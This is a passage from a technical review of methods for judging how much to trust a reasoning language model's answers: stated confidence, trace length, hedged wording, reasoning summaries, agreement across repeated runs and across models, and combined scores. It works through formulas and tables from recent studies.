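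High confidence can be nearly uninformative even in a recent model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers to research questions a confidence between 90% and 100%. In one condition, 123 answers fell in that range, with a mean confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. A threshold of 90% would not have filtered out the 21 wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence over more of the scale.

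A stronger setting of the same OpenAI model did somewhat better at forecasting its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had it choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. On the 87 that remained after an audit, the probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714. The model gave them before attempting the conjectures, so they do not show how well it can judge a finished proof.

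### Why reasoning can help while more effort hurts

These findings are consistent with the gains over ordinary models that Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues found, because the baselines differ. Suppose an ordinary model states 90% confidence on average and gets 40% of its answers right, a gap of 50 points. Suppose also that a reasoning model states 75% and gets 45% right at low effort, a gap of 30 points, and states 80% and gets 46% right at high effort, a gap of 34. The reasoning model would be better calibrated than the ordinary model at both effort levels, but worse calibrated at high effort than at low effort.

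The effect of more reasoning effort depends largely on the kind of question. On GPQA, more effort let the models solve problems they would otherwise have missed, and accuracy rose faster than confidence. On SimpleQA, it produced more text about facts the models mostly did not know. GPT-5's nearly equal scores at standard and high effort suggest that gains also stop once a model has enough tokens to finish. After that point, any further rise in confidence adds to the calibration error.

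A user can check where that point is by running a few hundred questions with known answers at two effort levels. If accuracy is the same, the lower level is cheaper and its confidence is probably no worse. If the higher level is more accurate, it may be worth paying for, but the user should recalculate any correction to the stated confidence. A correction fitted to o3-mini at low effort would have left its confidence in persistent errors about 7 points too high at high effort.

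## Token counts, reasoning summaries and wording as signs of confidence

Besides the model's stated confidence, a single run provides a count of reasoning tokens, the wording of the answer, and sometimes a summary of the reasoning. The evidence is best for the token count, because many researchers have measured how well the length of the reasoning ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct.

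### Why wrong answers tend to take longer

On an easy question, a reasoning model's first approach usually works and a quick check confirms it. On a hard one, the model may try several approaches. An attempt going wrong also often produces results that don't fit, which makes the model start again. A long trace can therefore mean that the question was hard for the model, that this attempt went badly, or both.

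*U-Space* (2026) pooled the traces of three models on four benchmarks. On all four, the median trace was longer for wrong answers than for right ones, by a factor of 1.33 to 4.79. But the lengths for right and wrong answers overlapped a great deal, so many long traces ended in right answers.

Training could also produce this pattern. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for reasoning models, divides the training signal for each response by the response's length. Long wrong responses are therefore penalised less per token, so a model can learn to write more when it is wrong. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, trained a 7B model on maths problems with GRPO and with a variant without this division. Over ten sets of questions, the average AUROC of length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after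 the variant. The division therefore doesn't seem to be the cause, although these gains are too small to show much about fully trained reasoning models.

### From a token count to a score

Length needs only a change of sign to become a confidence score, with fewer tokens meaning more confidence. To combine it with stated confidence, Devic and colleagues put both on the same scale and added them:

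score = (c − mean of c) / SD of c − (ℓ − mean of ℓ) / SD of ℓ

Here c is the stated confidence, ℓ is the length of the trace, and SD is the standard deviation over a batch of questions. Suppose a model averages 85% confidence with an SD of 10 points, and 4,000 reasoning tokens with an SD of 2,000. An answer with 90% confidence and 8,000 tokens scores 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. An answer with 85% confidence and 3,000 tokens scores 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so it ranks higher despite the lower stated confidence. The score is not a probability, but a user can convert it to one using questions with known answers.

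The mean and SD should come from one model, one effort setting and one type of task. In the *U-Space* data, TriviaQA lengths formed two clusters because the models' usual lengths differed. Effort settings also change trace length. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* that a shorter trace may show only that the model stopped sooner, so a short trace at low effort isn't a sign of confidence. Mixing tasks is also misleading. If a model solves a maths problem correctly in 6,000 tokens and gets a date wrong in 900, a ranking by raw length will rate the wrong answer as more confident.

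### How well length ranks answers

Devic and colleagues tested six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, using ten question sets and three ways of asking for confidence. On average, length and stated confidence had AUROCs within two or three points of each other for every model. The two signals were only loosely correlated, which is why adding them helped. For the four 32B models, the sum did better than either alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Length also worked about as well when the prompt didn't ask for confidence.

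The table gives the results for one of these models, OpenThinker2-32B. The last column uses the probability of the whole output, which requires log-probabilities.

| AUROC | Trace length | Count of 50 "forking" tokens | Output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.844 |
| MedQA | 0.795 | 0.789 | 0.801 |
| MMLU | 0.787 | 0.805 | 0.814 |
| NonambigQA | 0.746 | 0.766 | 0.770 |
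| SuperGPQA | 0.616 | 0.628 | 0.625 |
| Average of ten sets | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.744 |

Log-probabilities improved the average by less than two points, partly because they also partly reflect output length. The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls as the output gets longer.

Length may mostly reflect how hard the question is. To check this, Devic and colleagues sorted 10,000 maths problems into levels using difficulty ratings from GPT-4o. Length still ranked answers better than chance within each level, but difficulty also varies within these coarse levels. Length is therefore a reasonable guide to which answers in a batch need checking, but there is less reason to trust it for choosing between two answers to the same question.

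Althoubi found much higher figures on maths. Across eight open-weight models, output length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on maths problems with open answers, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The results also contradict Devic and colleagues' claim that length becomes informative only after reasoning training. On MATH-500, length worked as well for models that were not reasoning (0.878 on average) as for those that were (0.872), and it worked best for Gemma 3 27B, which is not a reasoning model. Althoubi attributes the gap between maths and multiple choice to the answer format, because response length varies far more on open maths problems. Answer format can't fully explain the results, since OpenThinker2 did best on TriviaQA, where the answers are open but short.

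Guessing limits any confidence score on multiple-choice questions, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Suppose a model gets a share a of the questions right, and a random guess is right with probability c. If the model either knows the answer or guesses at random, it knows K = (a − c) / (1 − c) of the answers. The answers it knows can outrank all the wrong ones, but lucky guesses can only tie with them, so the highest possible AUROC is

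K/a + ½ · (1 − K) · c/a

With four options and 70% accuracy, K is 0.6 and the limit on AUROC is 0.93. Gemma 3 12B scores 38.6% on GPQA Diamond, which lowers the limit to about 0.73. Guessing therefore explains some weak results on very hard exams, but not an AUROC of 0.6 from a model that gets most answers right.

On some tasks, longer traces go with better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) scored models on how fully and precisely they identified causal relationships, and most scored slightly higher when their traces were longer. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest. A user who took long traces as a sign of low confidence on this task would have tended to check the better answers first.

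Devic and colleagues and Althoubi measured their AUROCs on open-weight models, but the method requires only a token count. It should therefore also work on closed models whose reasoning-token counts are available, provided the user first checks, on questions with known answers, whether higher counts go with right or wrong answers and how strongly.

### What the hidden words would add

The "forking" tokens in the table are words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "alternatively", where the model could easily have gone in a different direction. Devic and colleagues found that counting them worked slightly better than length. Counting only the single best word in each set still gave an average AUROC of 0.724.

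Longer traces tend to contain more hedging expressions simply because they contain more words. Althoubi counted hedging expressions in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 and got an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after a statistical correction for length. When the trace is hidden, the token count therefore seems to provide most of the information that a hedge count would. Hedging may still provide some additional signal on particular tasks. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that, with length held constant, hedging was more frequent in the traces behind wrong answers on one task but not significantly different on another.

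*SELFDOUBT* (2026) uses a ratio to compare expressions of doubt in a trace with explicit self-checking. The idea is that a doubt is less worrying if the model has followed it up. The paper presents the method as suitable for any proprietary interface, but the method needs the trace, so it cannot work where the provider hides it.

### Combining length with confidence and agreement

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, used token counts to choose among several runs, including runs of a closed model. A recursive language model handles a very long document by keeping it outside the prompt and writing small programs to search it, and it can also call a language model on parts of the text. The researchers ran each question eight times and kept the runs that gave the most common answer. They then scored each remaining run as follows, where cₜ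 is the confidence the model stated at step t and ℓ is the total number of reasoning and output tokens:

s = ℓ · Σₜ ln cₜ

The logarithms are zero or negative, so the best score is the one closest to zero. A run with four steps at 95% confidence and 6,000 tokens scores about −1,230. A run with four steps at 90% and 3,500 tokens scores about −1,475, so the method picks the first run even though it is longer. If the stated confidence is 100% at every step, the score is zero however long the run is.

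The table compares the accuracy of one ordinary recursive run with that of the full method.

| Accuracy | Qwen3-Coder: one run | Eight runs, selected | GPT-5: one run | Eight runs, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 59.8% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 68.9% |
| BrowseComp+ | 37.1% | 59.7% | 86.0% | 92.4% |
| OOLONG | 45.7% | 51.8% | 53.0% | 65.5% |

Most of the improvement may come from having eight runs instead of one. The paper compares the methods at equal running time, which leaves out the extra computation because the eight runs happen in parallel. By the paper's formulas, all the runs that reach the second stage give the same answer, so length and stated confidence could change the result only when answers tie for most common or when matching answers differ in substance. Alizadeh and colleagues still report that the three signals together did better than any one alone. That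 could be true if ties were frequent, but the code and OOLONG sets have only 50 questions each, so a few ties could account for the difference.

The GPT-5 results show that an outside user can collect all three signals without the trace. The paper reports accuracy but not AUROC or calibration, so we can't tell from these results how well the score predicts whether an answer is right.

### Whether a summary keeps the doubts

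The useful part of a reasoning trace is often what the model considered and rejected. When Podolak and Verma had a separate model read whole traces, it could estimate confidence from the alternatives in them. A reasoning summary describes what the model did in more detail than a token count, but a summary written to explain how the model reached its answer will probably leave out approaches that failed.

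*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that summaries were a small fraction of the length of the reasoning they summarized, and that one summary presented a hedged recollection as a definite value. There seem to be no published tests of how well summaries predict whether an answer is right. The closest evidence is Yoon and colleagues' experiment on R1-Distill, in which removing alternatives and corrections from the traces made the model much more overconfident. People who read a summary that leaves these out may well become overconfident too.

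Until someone tests this, it is safer to use summaries only as evidence against an answer. If a summary shows that the model switched between 1961 and 1969, there is good reason to check the date. If it includes no alternative, the model may not have generated one, or the summariser may have left it out. A user who has a few hundred questions with known answers could have a second model count the alternatives in each summary, then see whether using that count alongside the token count raises the AUROC. The user would need to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the summariser.

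### Whether cautious wording reflects doubt

People tend to trust a firm answer more than a hesitant one, which makes sense only if the wording follows the model's confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on the steps of reasoning traces. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared the rating with three measures of the model's internal confidence:

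- Recurrent Confidence Chain combines token probabilities with the model's activations and carries doubt from earlier steps into later ones.
- DeepConf uses the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position, which show how sharply the model favours one continuation.
- Sampling consistency restarts the model from the same point in the trace ten times and takes the share of continuations that agree with the original step.

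For a step with decisiveness D and internal confidence C, faithfulness is 1 − |D − C|. Averages for the two main models ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, depending on the measure. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a model that always sounded 0.7 decisive while its internal confidence varied evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 would score 0.9, even though its wording would carry no information about its confidence. Rank correlations are more informative. Over whole traces, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf, which measures how predictable the text was, but only 0.10 with sampling consistency, which measures whether the model would reach the same step again.

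The wording was also a poor guide to accuracy across different kinds of question:

| | Legal questions: accuracy | Decisiveness | Humanity's Last Exam: accuracy | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B (distilled) | 76% | 0.67 | 6% | 0.68 |
| QwQ-32B | 82% | 0.62 | 11% | 0.55 |

The distilled model's wording was as confident on an exam it nearly always failed as on legal questions it mostly got right. These are averages for each set of questions, so the wording could still help rank answers within one set.

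Reasoning training made models sound more hesitant but did not lower their confidence on internal measures. On SuperGPQA, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after training on reasoning traces, while its DeepConf score rose from 0.74 to 0.79. On average, telling the models to express their uncertainty faithfully made almost no difference to how faithfully they did so.

Sampling consistency needs the text of the trace and an interface that lets the user cut the trace at a chosen step and make the model continue from there, although Gani and colleagues describe it as a black-box measure. A user who has only an encrypted block can't read the trace or restart the model partway through it. Even with access, the method takes a lot of compute. It samples up to 20 steps per trace and generates ten continuations of up to 200 tokens at each step, which can add 40,000 tokens to a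 single run.

The study scored the wording of traces, not of final answers, so it doesn't show how well a hedge in the visible answer indicates confidence when the trace is hidden. The results give little reason to rely on such hedges. If the model is asked to state its confidence as a number, the number is easier to check than a word like "probably".

### Scoring a visible trace against candidate answers

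The sliding-window method of Boubnovski Martell and colleagues ignores the tone of a trace and measures which answer its content is approaching. The researchers give the model a multiple-choice question without the options and have it write out its reasoning four times. For each option j, the method averages the cosine distance Dⱼ between the next-to-last window and the text of the option over the four traces. The nearest option becomes the answer, and its confidence is

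P(j) = exp(β · Dⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β · Dₖ)

The researchers fit β on questions with known answers. The fitted value is negative, so nearer options are more likely to be right. With β = −25, close to the fitted value for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MedQA, an option at a distance of 0.30 gets a confidence of about 58% when the other three are at 0.34, 0.36 and 0.38.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.82 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, the figures were 0.71 and 0.75. A version with four extra features beat agreement among ten runs on MedQA, by 0.18 for Gemini and 0.05 for Claude. On GPQA, it did about as well as agreement among four runs, slightly better for Gemini and slightly worse for Claude.

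Such comparisons are less direct because the two methods can pick different answers. In a separate test with open questions, the researchers therefore scored the answer selected by agreement. The trajectory score still ranked these answers better than agreement did, by a median of 0.06.

Their most prominent result is less useful in practice. Using four runs, a combination of the trajectory score, stated confidence and a third signal called coverage beat agreement among eight runs by a median of 0.075. Coverage measures whether a separate model's list of possible answers includes the right one. As the paper describes it, a judge decides this by comparing the list with the known answer, which isn't available for a new question.

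The trajectory score also needs candidate answers from outside the trace. With the model's own final answers as candidates on GPQA, the AUROC fell below chance, to 0.44 for Gemini and 0.32 for Claude. The score can also be misleadingly high when the runs share an error. It tended to be higher for wrong answers when no run had proposed the right option than when at least one had, because without that option nothing pulled the traces away from the mistake. Stated confidence mostly avoided this reversal, but it was close to chance at telling the two cases apart.

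The method is black-box only when the model shows its reasoning, as Gemini and Claude did in these tests, because it scores windows of the reasoning trace. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with the same limitation, which looks for the faulty step in a solution. Its simpler version gives low confidence to steps that have no counterpart in other solutions that reached the right answer, so it needs visible steps and several solutions to the same question already marked right or wrong. A user of a hidden-trace model could ask for a written explanation and score that, but the model would write it after settling on an answer and might leave out its failed attempts.

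## Agreement between answers from repeated long runs

A single run may go well or badly by chance, so a user can run the question again and check whether the model gives the same answer. Because each run produces a new trace, the variation among answers shows how much the result depends on the path the reasoning happened to take. The user compares only the final answers, so the method works just as well when the provider hides the traces.

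### How to calculate the agreement score

The user sends the same question K times, in separate requests so that no run has access to an earlier answer. The next step is to group the equivalent answers and take the share of the largest group. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write this as

agreement = (1/K) · Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = â]

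where â is the most common answer and each term is 1 if run i gave that answer and 0 if it did not. They break ties at random. If seven of ten runs answer 1969 and three answer 1961, the user reports 1969 with a score of 0.7.

A simple program can group answers that are option letters or numbers. Free-text answers are harder to group because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "August 2, 1990" and "2 August 1990". In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to group the answers.

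The number of possible answers also affects how to interpret agreement. With four options, the largest group always has at least a quarter of the runs, even if the model guesses. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999, guesses would almost never match. A score of 0.5 is therefore much less likely to come from guessing on AIME than on a multiple-choice exam.

### What two runs can show

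K runs can produce at most K different scores. With two runs, the score is 1 if their answers match and 0.5 if they do not, so many right answers tie with wrong ones.

Let a be the rate at which the two runs agree when the chosen answer is right, and b the rate at which they agree when it is wrong. A right answer scores higher than a wrong one only if the runs agree on the first and disagree on the second, which happens in a share a(1 − b) of right-wrong pairs. The scores tie if the runs agree on both or disagree on both. Counting each tie as half a win gives

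AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½ · [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = 0.5 + (a − b)/2

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, the AUROC is 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.70, and half of all the pairs are ties.

At the same rates, the score is not the probability that an answer is right. Suppose 70 of 100 chosen answers are right. The two runs agree on 63 of those and on 15 of the 30 wrong ones, so an answer with a score of 1 is right in 63 of 78 cases, or 81%. An answer with a score of 0.5 is right in 7 of 22 cases, or 32%. A user can estimate these percentages by running a few hundred questions with known answers twice each, and then use them in place of 1 and 0.5.

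More runs give a finer scale, but the score is still too high on average, because the user picks the most common answer and measures its share in the same runs. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. The true share is 0.5, but the expected score is 0.75 with two runs, about 0.69 with five and about 0.56 with 50.

To avoid this, Wang and colleagues choose the answer in one half of the runs and measure its share in the other half. The result can be slightly too low if the answer chosen in the first half is not the one the model gives most often. With 50 runs per question, the split lowered ECE in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.006 to 0.020. The bias that splitting corrects is larger with few runs, but then there are also fewer runs to split.

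### What a long run settles by itself

When asked for a date, an ordinary model that answers immediately may give 1961 in one run and 1969 in the next, so its uncertainty appears as disagreement between runs. A reasoning model may consider both years in a single trace and reject one before it answers. Del and colleagues point out that one long run may therefore capture uncertainty that would take several runs of an ordinary model to reveal. If the model rejects the same year in most traces, its answers will mostly agree, even if that year was correct.

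Results on ordinary models may not carry over to reasoning models. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) found that agreement ranked GPT-4o's answers better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.824 against 0.663 on GSM8K and 0.693 against 0.641 on a set of factual questions. Del and colleagues tested three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks, with up to eight runs per question, and found that stated confidence ranked answers better on average. Podolak and Verma reported a strong result for semantic entropy, but it came from short answers without reasoning, so it is not evidence about long runs.

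Del and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at low and high effort. For the same total number of tokens, agreement was a much weaker signal of correctness at high effort in maths, physics and psychology, while stated confidence remained a strong one. This is probably partly because the same number of tokens allows fewer long runs than short ones, so the agreement score can take fewer values. High effort may also have fixed the errors that disagreement would have exposed, leaving those that are harder to detect.

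### The repeated-answer test from 2024 and a newer version

In 2024, Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini the same SimpleQA questions 100 times each, at a temperature of 1. They took the most frequent answer to each question and compared its frequency with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency for all four models, and was roughly equal to frequency for o1-preview.

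This was an encouraging result for an early reasoning model, but the way answers were grouped may have made the model look better calibrated than it was. Wei and colleagues counted two answers as the same only if the text matched, and about a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, which a model can write in several ways. Counting equivalent answers separately lowers their measured frequency, which can hide overconfidence.

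Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on five closed models, with 50 runs per question. They used SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam and PopQA, which has many questions about little-known people and things. The table shows three of the models. Adding ECE to accuracy again gives an upper limit on the mean score.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Mean agreement (at most) | ECE, agreement | ECE, stated confidence |
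|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.53 | 0.198 | 0.515 |
| SimpleQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.482 | 0.83 | 0.353 | 0.203 |
| SimpleQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.609 | 0.79 | 0.181 | 0.377 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.4 | 0.101 | 0.57 | 0.470 | 0.680 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.205 | 0.66 | 0.457 | 0.456 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.151 | 0.69 | 0.536 | 0.792 |
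| PopQA | GPT-5.4 | 0.399 | 0.67 | 0.272 | 0.376 |
| PopQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.90 | 0.397 | 0.277 |
| PopQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.508 | 0.82 | 0.313 | 0.459 |

Agreement far exceeded accuracy in every row. On SimpleQA, Claude's most common answer appeared in about 83% of runs but was right 48% of the time.

However, these models probably did little reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude's accuracy was about half of what Zhai and colleagues measured for the same model, and GPT-5.4's was far below their figure for the older GPT-5.2. Wang and colleagues also list a fourth model, Grok 4.20, as non-reasoning. The test therefore does not show that agreement has become less reliable in reasoning models since o1-preview.

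The comparison with stated confidence is also uneven, because Wang and colleagues counted any reply without a readable confidence as 100% confident. This would have made stated confidence look worse for any model that often left the number out. They report ECE but not AUROC, so their results don't show which score is better for choosing answers to check.

### When the runs agree on a wrong answer

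Agreement measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is correct. If a model wrongly answers 1961 in 80% of its runs, a thousand runs will bring the score very close to 0.8.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, none of which are reasoning models. In 77% of GPT-4.1's results on GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of the runs agreed, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. GPT-4.1-mini had lower average agreement than GPT-4.1 (0.82 against 0.89) but was slightly more accurate.

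When GPT-4.1-mini reasoned step by step in writing, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%, while its overall error rate fell by only six points. Ding considers the evidence that reasoning makes agreement a better signal marginal. Ding also found that some of the agreement on GPQA came from a preference for options in certain positions. A user can reduce this effect by changing the order of the options between runs.

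Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the same data to study why wrong answers agree so strongly. For each question, they estimated how often the model gave each answer in other batches of runs, then simulated independent runs with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in GPT-4.1's wrong batches on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open-weight models they tested themselves, it reproduced nearly all of it.

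Runs can therefore agree on a wrong answer just because the model consistently favors it, without any special link between the runs. The rest of GPT-4.1's agreement may come from participants writing their own prompts, since allowing the model's preferences to vary between batches more than accounts for it.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5, a closed reasoning model, and other models on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions five times each and gave the same answer every time on 92.8% of them. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. The paper calls this gain negligible and the errors of frontier models deterministic, but voting corrected 18 of the roughly 28 errors in GPT-5's first run.

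The other four runs are a valuable check for a user who takes the first answer. Agreement among all five is a two-valued score, so the two-run formula applies, and the published figures imply an AUROC of at least 0.79. Agreement is much less useful for a user who takes the majority answer, because voting removes errors that come from one bad trace and leaves those the model makes consistently, which agreement cannot detect. About ten errors remained after the vote, and on missed questions the models typically chose the same wrong option all five times. If the runs were unanimous on all ten, agreement would rank the majority answers slightly worse than chance.

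A smaller test on TriviaQA also found repeated errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checked answers from Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek against three more runs. All three runs repeated the mistake for two of Sonnet's eight wrong answers and four of DeepSeek's nine.

Disagreement can also be misleading, because it may come from an unclear question rather than missing knowledge. Nan and colleagues describe a model asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some runs answered Robert Borden, who served until July, and others Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. The researchers had a second model read ten answers to each uncertain question and judge whether the uncertainty came from ambiguity or missing knowledge. A user who finds such an ambiguity should rewrite the question before paying for more runs.

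### Whether reinforcement learning narrows the answers

Reinforcement learning could make wrong consensus more common by reducing the range of answers a model gives. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) measured this range in two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math and Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers sampled 256 responses per question before and after training and calculated the entropy of the final answers. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original model almost never got right. On harder questions, the trained models often concentrated on wrong answers.

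*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that standard reinforcement learning suppresses unlikely words that would have started a different line of reasoning. Repeated runs then become variations on the same flawed argument, so comparing them reveals little.

Ma and colleagues go further and present a proof that training only for right answers puts all the probability on a single response unless something preserves variety, but their argument does not establish this. Any mixture of right responses earns the full reward, so putting all the probability on one is only one of many best solutions. The number of right responses that survive also doesn't affect agreement if they all give the same answer. The danger is in questions the model gets wrong, which Ma and colleagues cover only by arguing that the model's certainty carries over to similar inputs.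 In their experiment, training raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but they did not measure confidence by agreement between runs.

When training reduces the variety of a model's answers, agreement can become a better or worse signal. Suppose that before training, two runs agree on 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.70. If training raises these rates to 90% and 60%, the AUROC falls to 0.65. If it raises them to 90% and 40%, the AUROC rises to 0.75. A fall in entropy alone does not show whether agreement grew more on right or wrong answers, so it cannot be used to determine whether the signal improved.

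There is good evidence that reasoning models' answers still vary enough between runs for agreement to be useful. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on maths, science and factual questions. For each question, they scored one answer by the share of 100 further runs that gave the same answer.

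| Average over 36 combinations of model and question set | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with 100 further runs | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |

Agreement had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on maths but 0.144 on the other questions. Most users should expect agreement to have a much smaller lead over stated confidence than it did here, because few would pay for 100 long runs. Scoring a single answer also helps agreement, because an unusual mistake gets a low score, whereas a majority vote would have replaced it.

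Zollo and colleagues varied the temperature of the extra runs between 0.5 and 0.9 and found no significant effect on their results. Being unable to set the temperature on closed models may therefore matter little, although they tested no closed models. They acknowledge that agreement will fail as a measure of confidence when a model is consistently wrong.

### Checking the answer with a different model

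A different model may not make the same mistake as the first. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defines agreement across models like agreement across runs, but with one answer from each of several independently trained models. The score is the share of models that give the most common answer. Using five models takes five answers, the same number as running one model five times.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested the idea on five ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When one model's answers agreed closely, the other models disagreed with it more if it was wrong than if it was right. They measured how similar the answers were within one model and between models, and used the difference as a second uncertainty score. Adding this score to the uncertainty from repeated runs improved the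 ranking of answers on ten tasks with long answers. The method uses only the generated text, so it could work on closed models.

Different models make many of the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models used to judge other models' output, found that errors were about as correlated between providers as within one, so choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent answers.

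A vote among models can provide a useful confidence score even when it is less accurate than the best model alone. The user can keep the best model's answer and use a second model only as a check. The two-run formula also applies here, where a and b are the rates at which the second model agrees with the best model's right and wrong answers, respectively. If another run of the best model agrees with 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, the AUROC is 0.65. A second model that agrees with 80% and 30% would raise it to 0.75, even though it disagrees with more of the right answers.

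## Combining agreement with stated confidence

A user who runs a question twice and asks for a confidence each time can measure both agreement and stated confidence from the same runs. With only two runs, many right answers get the same agreement score as wrong ones, and stated confidence can help separate them. Adding the two signals requires no further runs and uses only the answers and stated confidences, so it works when the provider hides the chain of thought.

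Researchers were combining agreement with stated confidence before reasoning models existed. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, Chen and Mueller (2023) took a weighted average of a consistency score and the model's own rating of its answer. In March 2026, Del and colleagues tested whether combining the two still helps with reasoning models, where one long run may already resolve much of the uncertainty.

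### The formula and the order it produces

Each run ends with an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100, which the user divides by 100. The user then finds the most common answer â and averages the confidence over the m runs that gave it:

mean confidence = (1/m) · Σ cᵢ, over the runs with aᵢ = â

combined score = λ · agreement + (1 − λ) · mean confidence

Del and colleagues set λ, the weight used to combine agreement with stated confidence, to 0.5. The mean confidence includes only the runs that gave the selected answer. If two runs disagree, the program picks one of their answers at random, and the mean is the confidence stated in that run.

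Here are four questions with two runs each:

| Question | The two answers | Stated confidence | Agreement | Mean confidence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | same | 95% and 85% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | same | 70% and 60% | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| C | different | 95% for the chosen answer | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.725 |
| D | different | 70% for the chosen answer | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Mean confidence alone would rank C first and B last. The combined score ranks both questions with matching answers above both questions with different ones. Matching answers raise the combined score by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, so C could rank above B only if its mean confidence were more than 0.5 higher, and here it is 0.30 higher. Reasoning models seldom state a confidence much below 50%, so a question with different answers should rarely rank above one with matching answers. With two runs, the score therefore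 sorts mostly by agreement, then by stated confidence within each group.

Stated confidence has more influence when there are more runs, because neighbouring levels of agreement are closer together. With eight runs, they are only 0.125 apart. An answer that seven of eight runs give with 95% confidence scores about 0.91, slightly more than the 0.90 for a unanimous answer with 80% confidence.

### Results in three domains

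The models were gpt-oss-20b at high effort, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Of the 17 tasks, three were in maths, eight in science (including economics) and six in the humanities (including business). Most of the 17 were subjects from the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. The researchers generated ten runs per question, each up to 60,000 tokens long. To estimate what a user with K runs would get, they repeatedly drew K of the ten at random, calculated the AUROC for each task, and averaged the results.

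| AUROC | Maths | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, two runs averaged | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence, eight runs averaged | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, two runs | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
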